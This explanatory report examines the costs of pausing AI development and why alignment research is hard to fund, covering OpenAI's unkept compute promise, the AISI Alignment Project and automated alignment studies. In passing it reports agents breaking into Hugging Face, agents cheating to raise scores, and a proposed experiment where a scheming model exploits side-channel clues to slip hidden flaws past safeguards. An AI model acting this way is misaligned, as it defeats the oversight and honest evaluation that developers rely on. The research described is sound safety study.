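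A country's lead affects more people. Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI because the leading countries can shape the rules for its use, and that their main task is to avoid squandering their advantage in computing power. LawAI, a legal research institute, suggests in a commentary that the benefits of a lead might grow faster than the lead. In its illustrative example, AI that is 5 per cent better than a rival's yields about 5 per cent more of the world's output, but AI that is 10 per cent better yields 20 per cent more. If this pattern is right, a pause that shrinks a country's lead could be expensive even if the country stays in front.

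American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to a passage by Amodei that StanislavKrym quotes, but a pause of a year or two would not necessarily lose them the lead. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) explains why a follower may need more time to catch up than the number of months it is behind. A follower improves partly through its own research and partly by learning from the leader. When the leader stops, the follower has less and less left to learn, so it slows down as it catches up. In Gan's scenario, a follower that is six months behind initially gets 81 per cent of its progress from learning from the leader, and it needs 12 months to catch up.

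The leader has less time if the follower relies more on its own research. A follower that is also six months behind, but has as much computing power as the leader and learns nothing from it, catches up in 4.4 months. Better security can give the leader more time. If it halved the rate at which the leader's methods spread, the leader could pause for about 15 months.

In Gan's model, a pause of up to a year reduces risk almost as much when only the leading country pauses as when both do. If both countries race at full speed, the chance of a global catastrophe is 80 per cent. A 12-month pause reduces it to 29 per cent if the leader pauses alone and 27 per cent if both pause. The main advantage of a shared pause is that it can last longer. A shared pause of 24 months reduces the chance to 7 per cent, and one of 36 months reduces it to 2.3 per cent.

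All these figures depend on the very strong assumption that the first country to develop the most advanced AI safely can also end the danger from the other country's AI. Without that assumption, a shared 24-month pause leaves the chance of catastrophe at 79 per cent, because the less careful follower eventually finishes developing its own AI. Gan's results therefore support combining a shared pause with an agreement that both countries will do the safety work.

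A shared pause also becomes harder to maintain over time. Both countries keep acquiring chips, so either could advance faster if it secretly broke the agreement. The time the follower would need to catch up falls from 12 months at the start to 8.6 months after a year and 5.7 months after two. Inspectors then have to detect cheating sooner, which costs more. With Gan's invented values for the costs and benefits, both countries would accept the necessary inspections for almost 19 months. Halving the cost of inspections extends this to about 32 months.

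Gan describes the AI Futures Project's plan for the United States and China, which includes a five-year pause. That may be long enough for safety research, but it is far longer than the agreement lasts in Gan's main example. The plan's supporters would need cheaper inspections, limits on new chips or some other way to make an agreement last longer.

Bostrom lists other ways a pause can fail. If it comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to stop later, when stopping would help. An exemption for national security could move the work into secret military programmes. Computing power and better methods could accumulate during the pause and cause a sudden jump in AI capabilities when it ends. A temporary ban could also become permanent, and nobody would ever receive the benefits. He gives no probabilities for these outcomes, and several depend on how governments design the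 pause. For instance, a short halt with a fixed end date is less likely to become permanent than a ban without one.

### What investors and economies would lose

A lot of money now depends on AI continuing to improve. Axios reports that roughly 40 per cent of the stock market is tied to AI and that a record third of American wealth is in the same shares. When Amodei called for a slowdown in September, Digital Journal's *Slow the AI race?* (2026) described optimism about AI as the main driver of the previous year's stock market gains. A pause that weakened this optimism would hurt many people besides the owners of AI companies, including workers whose pension funds hold the shares.

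Forecasts of an ordinary fall in AI investment give some idea of the economic damage a pause could do. The research firm Capital Economics expects American shares to end 2027 about 17 per cent below their October 2026 peak (Ma, 2026, *Stocks will tumble much further as AI investment will slow next year*). It expects AI investment to grow more slowly in 2027 and fall in 2028, which would also reduce economic output. The firm still thinks a recession is unlikely if demand for AI services holds up (EconoTimes, 2026, *Capital Economics Says AI Pullback Could Slow U.S. Growth Without Recession*). It considers Taiwan and Korea, which supply much of the equipment, more exposed than the United States.

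American households could suffer even if the direct effect on output is small. EconoTimes' *AI Investment Pullback Could Slow U.S. Consumption Through Falling Stock Values* (2026) describes the economist Menzie Chinn's argument. The United States imports much of its AI equipment, so buying less of it would reduce imports as well as investment, which would limit the direct effect on output. But people spend less when their shares lose value, and one estimate attributes about half of the growth in American consumption in 2025 to stock market wealth.

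None of these forecasts is about a pause for safety, which could have larger or smaller effects. If companies paused training more capable models, they could still sell the ones they have and use the spare computing power to serve more customers. A sudden ban of unknown length would probably frighten investors much more than a limited delay announced in advance. Anthropic's shares rose despite its six-week delay.

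Investors may also lose this money without a pause. The Nasdaq lost all its gains for the year in the week Anthropic's shares began trading, and an investment firm quoted in Institutional Investor's *The AI Trade Has Lost Its Mania* blamed expectations that were "just too high". Some investors even welcome slower growth. In *An AI slowdown that takes some air out of the exuberance*, Ma (2026) reports one Wall Street veteran's view that limits on AI spending could make the boom last longer.

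Financial losses are a serious political obstacle to a pause because voters and donors notice them immediately. They are a weaker moral reason against pausing than the deaths Bostrom describes, since share prices can recover. The size of the losses also depends partly on investors' belief that AI will keep improving quickly without a disaster. If the formal arguments are right, some of the wealth a pause would destroy exists only because investors have not accounted for that risk.

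### When the price is worth paying

In a rough comparison of lives, whether a pause is worthwhile depends on the risk from AI and how quickly safety work reduces it. If superintelligence would end all deaths as soon as it arrived, each month of delay would mean about 5 million preventable deaths, or 0.06 per cent of humanity. A month's delay would then be worthwhile if it lowered the chance that AI kills everyone by more than 0.06 percentage points. This overstates the deaths caused by delay, because even a superintelligence would need time to develop and distribute treatments.

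| Chance of catastrophe without delay | Speed of safety research | Effect of an early month's delay | Worth 5 million lives? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | Gan's rate | About 3 points | Yes, more than 40 times over |
| 5% | Gan's rate | About 0.4 points | Yes, about 6 times over |
| 5% | 5% a year | About 0.02 points | No |

In the table, every catastrophe kills everyone. Some people might survive a loss of control, and allowing for that would weaken the case for delay. Giving weight to future generations would strengthen that case considerably and could reverse the answer in the last row.

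The comparison also shows that someone can accept a 5 per cent risk and reasonably oppose a pause, but only if she believes either that safety research is slow and future generations matter little, or that the pause would fail for one of Bostrom's reasons. Amodei can't easily make the first argument, because he thinks a year or two of alignment work would greatly reduce the risk. His remaining reason not to stop altogether is what rivals would do in the meantime.

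How much that matters depends on the length of the pause. A front-runner with a lead like the one in Gan's scenario could pause for several months, perhaps a year, and still be ahead. A government that believes several years are needed can't get them by pausing alone, so it has to persuade its rivals to stop too and find a way to check that they have.

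## Why is it hard to turn the arguments into funded alignment research?

Alignment research is the least demanding response to the arguments because it doesn't require a company to give up its lead or a government to trust a rival, and people can support it even if they think the risk is small. Even so, the world spends very little on it compared with what it spends on making AI more capable.

### How much money and how many people

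There is no reliable total of alignment research funding, partly because funders count different things. "AI safety" usually includes policy work, tests for dangerous abilities and training for new researchers as well as alignment research. Companies often report alignment together with security and monitoring, and frontier developers don't publish comparable figures for any of these.

One of the clearest figures is for the Alignment Project, a fund led by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). It started in July 2025 with just over £15 million and grew to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Canada's $1 million share pays for four projects at up to $165,000 a year each, as Brooks (2026) reports in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*. Philanthropic funders give more in total. Their figures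 in the table come from *AI safety funder bulletin*, which combines announced plans with estimates.

| Funder | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project | £27 million in its first round | Alignment research |
| Longview | Over $60 million in 2025, and about $350 million in 2026 if it keeps up the pace of the first half | Not limited to alignment |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $100 million planned for 2026 | Not limited to alignment |
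| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $20–40 million planned | Not limited to alignment |

Adding the money research groups receive to the money funders give would count some of it twice. For example, the research organisation FAR.AI secured more than $30 million in 2025, and *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists the Survival and Flourishing Fund among its supporters.

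The Information reported that OpenAI spent $6.7 billion on research and development in the first half of 2025, or about $37 million a day. One day's spending would roughly cover the Alignment Project's first round. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spent around $400 billion on data centres and other capital projects in 2025. The three philanthropic funders in the table expect to give just under $500 million in 2026, about 0.12 per cent of that capital spending. Ten times as much would still be only about 1 per cent. The comparison is rough, because data centres also serve customers and companies pay for alignment work of their own.

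Staff numbers are just as approximate. Stephen McAleese, who has tracked the field's growth, estimated that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2025. AISI has recruited over 100 technical staff, according to AISI's *The Alignment Project*, but not all of them study alignment.

Alignment research is hard to fund partly for commercial reasons. A better model brings in customers, whereas a published alignment method helps every developer, including those that paid nothing for it. In Gan's model of three racing companies, each company counts only a third of the risk it creates, and for the same reason it would count only a third of the risk its research removes.

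### OpenAI's promise of 20 per cent

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team, Superalignment, to work out how to control AI far more intelligent than people. The company said superintelligence could lead to human extinction and admitted it had no way to stop such a system from going rogue. It promised the work "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". As announced, the plan came close to applying the arguments directly.

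About six people familiar with the team's work said that OpenAI never kept the promise. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reports that managers repeatedly turned down the team's requests for more chips, even though it was far below its 20 per cent. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024. OpenAI then disbanded the team of about 25 and reassigned the remaining members. A later *New Yorker* investigation, summarised by Tech Brew, put the team's share at around 1 to 2 per cent, on the oldest hardware. OpenAI had other safety teams, so this wasn't all it spent on safety.

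The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the company's supply had grown tenfold by the fourth year, a fifth of the 2023 amount would have been 2 per cent of the total. The timing was also vague. One of Kahn's sources said nobody told the team whether to expect 20 per cent every year, 5 per cent a year, or very little until the final year. Managers could therefore refuse each request without clearly breaking the promise.

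Most sources who discussed the timing said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman and then lost his influence in the company. One said the team had struggled from the beginning. After the resignations, Altman and Brockman said OpenAI would concentrate on rigorous testing and empirical work. That strategy is defensible, but it puts less effort into the future systems that the arguments are mainly about.

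Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that, after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI introduced monitoring that adds about 20 per cent to computing costs. The percentage is similar to the one OpenAI promised in 2023, but monitoring watches for bad behaviour in current models and does not make future ones aligned, so it doesn't fulfil that promise. It does suggest that OpenAI could bear a large safety cost when the company benefited immediately.

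### From a warning to an experiment

Governments and donors don't have products that need the same chips as alignment research, but they do need specific projects to fund. Bostrom warned that a machine might cooperate only until it was strong enough not to. Someone who accepts this argument still has to work out what to test.

In *Our priority research areas*, AISI turned the general worry into two questions: how to prevent AI systems from taking actions that threaten collective security, even if they try to, and how to design systems that don't try. These are more specific than the original warning, but neither specifies an experiment yet.

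In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) give an example of the next step, a research proposal written by an AI model. The proposal is to study how a scheming model would attack the safeguards around it. Researchers would build a coding environment in which one model tries to insert hidden security flaws and another tries to catch it. In some runs the attacker would know only how the safeguards work, and in others it would also see clues available to a model in real use, such as delays in the system's responses. If the clues made attacks more successful, developers would know which ones to hide.

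One or two people could carry out this project in a few months, but it leaves out much of Bostrom's argument. The researchers would set the model up to attack, so they would learn whether the safeguards work, but not whether a model would turn against its developers without being asked. No experiment of this kind provides a method for aligning superintelligence, and Hubinger says Anthropic does not yet have a plan for doing that.

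### Choosing between proposals

Once researchers have proposals, funders have to choose between them. The Alignment Project received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions. AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60, including these three:

- LawZero, a non-profit founded by Yoshua Bengio, is building an AI in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them. It trains the checker to act as little as possible like an agent with aims of its own.
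- The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are applying the theory of incentives and information to the control of AI systems.
- Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a training method whose results should be easier to predict.

These projects depend on different ideas about what is missing, so a funder can't easily rank them. When OpenAI contributed to the fund, it wrote that "we do not yet know which approaches will prove most durable".

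Baig and colleagues measured how much specialists disagree by asking ten safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, to score 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Four researchers read each proposal. At first, two researchers comparing the same pair of proposals preferred the same one only 53 per cent of the time, barely above chance.

The researchers then discussed their differences in pairs. Differing expectations about how a technique or a future AI would behave caused 23 per cent of the disagreements. Another 21 per cent came from people giving different weight to importance, feasibility and novelty, and 17 per cent came from one person misreading a proposal. More careful reading might have helped with the misreadings, but it would not have settled the other two kinds of disagreement.

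For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher strongly preferred one proposal after discussion. They estimate that other experienced researchers would agree with these choices 77 per cent of the time. Fable 5, the best AI model they tested, matched the choices 60 per cent of the time, which is only just distinguishable from guessing given a margin of error of about ten points. None of the other models did clearly better than chance.

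The human figure is less reassuring than it looks because it applies to unusually clear cases. The 53 per cent is closer to what a funder would face with ordinary applications. The human figure also measures agreement rather than accuracy, since nobody carried out the proposals to see which produced better research.

The test may underrate both people and models. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* calculated that the researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal, and objected that Fable 5 used little reasoning and couldn't search the web. Some of the model's errors may also be easy to correct. Baig and colleagues report that Fable 5 scored 69 per cent when the two proposals answered different questions, but did badly when both answered the same question. It tended to favour the more direct answer, despite instructions not to judge proposals that way.

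### Measuring whether a project worked

Research is easier to automate when there is a score to improve. In the August 2026 study *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave AI agents ten failures to mitigate, all of which researchers already knew how to measure. These included deception, power-seeking and sycophancy (agreeing with users when they are wrong).

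The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, worked in a loop:

1. They read earlier research and proposed a way to retrain a small open model.
2. A monitoring model checked the plan for cheating, such as training on the test questions.
3. The agents trained the model for about half an hour on one chip.
4. A separate program scored the result, and the agents used the score to choose their next attempt.

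Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours and shared what they found. Their score on each test was the share of the possible improvement they achieved:

(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

For example, a method that raised a model's honesty score from 60 to 90 out of 100 would close 75 per cent of the gap to a perfect score.

Across the ten failures, the agents closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap, according to Anthropic's summary. For each failure, their leading method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. The methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

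Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked on AI safety for two and a half years on average. The ideas covered seven of the failures, and the agents beat the best human idea on all seven, taking 6.4 hours on average.

The contest favoured the agents because their result was the best of about 150 attempts, while the researchers had up to eight hours each and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat it as a direct comparison. Their check for side effects was also loose. The retrained models became worse at following instructions in all ten cases, by around 10 points in five of them, but still passed because the tests were too small to establish a decline of that size.

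The study still suggests that a lack of ideas is no longer the main constraint where researchers can measure a failure well. Giving the agents a human idea to start from didn't improve their results. The agents were also cheap. At about $4 an hour each, five of them running for 48 hours would cost about $960, not counting the chips, compared with $1,200 for one researcher working eight hours at the study's rate.

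Chen and colleagues' results are much weaker evidence about the failures that the formal arguments describe. The study measured power-seeking partly by how a small model plays text-based adventure games. Such a model can't gain real power, so a better score is weak evidence about the highly capable planners that Omohundro and Bostrom had in mind. The agents optimised benchmark scores, so they had no target for failures that are too new or rare to have a benchmark. Chen and colleagues also didn't test whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks.

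When there is no good way to score alignment research, people have to judge it themselves, and they could be wrong without knowing it. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that automated research could convince developers that a badly misaligned system is safe, even if no AI is trying to sabotage the work. Part of the problem is that studies can share the same mistake. Suppose ten studies each have a 10 per cent chance of wrongly finding a model safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion. If they all depend on the same doubtful assumption, it could be as high as 10 per cent. The paper points out that copies of one AI share their training and that human researchers share biases too, so more studies may increase confidence without adding much evidence.

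### Finding people to supervise the work

Carlsmith has argued for automating alignment research because human researchers are slow and scarce. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* concentrates on AI that can do this research at least as well as the top human experts. Until such AI exists and people have reason to trust it, automation also creates more work for supervisors. The research group Arcadia Impact found that each of its automated runs produced a couple of hundred jargon-filled batches of code changes. According to *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, researchers who looked through the logs often formed mistaken impressions, and the agents sometimes cheated when told to raise a score. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by agents that reran the same method to try to get a lucky result.

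Grant programmes need experienced people as well. AISI's staff helped the 101 shortlisted applicants improve their plans, outside experts reviewed the full proposals, and AISI offers successful applicants an alignment researcher to discuss their work with. In March 2026 AISI expected to reopen applications that summer, but it now says it is unlikely to run a similar programme this year. The change could be due to a shortage of reviewers, a shortage of money or new priorities.

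A company can find people faster by moving them from other work. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that the staff Anthropic is reassigning come from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running finished models). The more than 100 people are moving to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, so only some of them will do alignment research. Andrew Trask's estimates imply that Anthropic had about 5,400 employees in July, which makes 100 people about 2 per cent of its workforce, though a larger share of its technical staff.

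The move suggests that skilled people are scarce even for a company with plenty of money. Anthropic took engineers away from its next product instead of trying to hire more than 100 outsiders. These engineers know how to train frontier models, which few outside researchers do. But many are probably new to alignment and will need guidance from the few people with experience in it.

### What a regulator could do with the results

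Even after a successful project, a government may not know what to require. A regulator impressed by Chen's study could set a minimum score for honesty, but developers might train their models to pass that test. Chen and colleagues found that improvements from optimising a single benchmark did not carry over to others. They also warn that benchmarks need updating as models become more capable, so a score fixed in law could soon be out of date. Alignment tests can also be inconclusive, as Anthropic's tests of biological knowledge were.

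Other projects are even further from producing a rule. If Silverstein and Ganguli succeed, developers will be better able to predict the results of training, but a regulator would still have to decide how predictable those results must be.

This may help explain why existing laws leave so much to companies. California's SB 53 requires developers to publish and follow a safety framework but doesn't define what would make a model aligned, and Europe's code of practice lets them choose their own criteria for acceptable risk. Lobbying is part of the explanation, but a legislator who wanted a stricter rule on loss of control would also struggle to find a well-tested standard to put in it.

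The research is also harder to justify to a finance ministry because regulators don't use it. The British government justified the Alignment Project partly on economic grounds, arguing that solving alignment would remove one of the largest barriers to people adopting AI.

### Are money and computing power the real shortage?

Some people in the field think these difficulties are secondary and that alignment mainly lacks resources. DIGIT reports that Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist and one of Bowkis's co-authors, called alignment "one of the most urgent and under-resourced challenges of our time". The Superalignment team is good evidence for this view. It had experienced leaders and a research programme, but one of Kahn's sources said a lack of computing power held back its more ambitious ideas.

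The number of applications to AISI also supports the case for larger budgets. Its 60 awards average about £450,000. Funding all 800 applicants at that rate would have cost around £360 million, or less than two weeks of OpenAI's research and development spending in early 2025. Disagreement between experts may even strengthen the case, because a funder who can't tell which of two reasonable projects is better can pay for both.

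But AISI shortlisted only one applicant in eight and then funded most of the shortlist. This suggests that strong proposals were much scarcer than applications, although AISI may have kept the shortlist short to fit its budget. Many useful experiments are also fairly cheap. The human-written proposals that Baig and colleagues started from called for one or two people for four months and up to $15,000 a month for computing. Some people in the field argue that the field is too small to absorb billions of dollars for research.

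*A genealogy of AI safety*, which traces 18 research directions from 2005 to June 2026, finds that funding and research attention rarely coincide and that one tends to lag the other by years. A larger budget could therefore arrive too late for the work that most needs it, or keep paying for a direction that researchers have begun to leave.

Which shortage matters more probably depends on where the research is done. Outside the companies, grants can pay for work on small open models, and the main limits are too few experienced people and too little agreement about what to test. Researchers inside a frontier developer can study the most capable models, but they compete with product teams for chips.

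In an experiment at Anthropic, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 write training data for an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 closed 65 per cent of the gap on an automated alignment audit. The released version of Opus 4.8, which had been through Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72 per cent. Outside researchers could not have run this test without Anthropic's help, because they don't have early versions of its models.

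Computing power will probably become more important as models improve. Chen and colleagues expect that some of the harder failures will appear only when agents work for days at a time, and that researchers will need many long runs to observe them reliably. Small grants can't pay for that many long runs on frontier models, so the research will depend on how much computing power developers are willing, or required, to provide.
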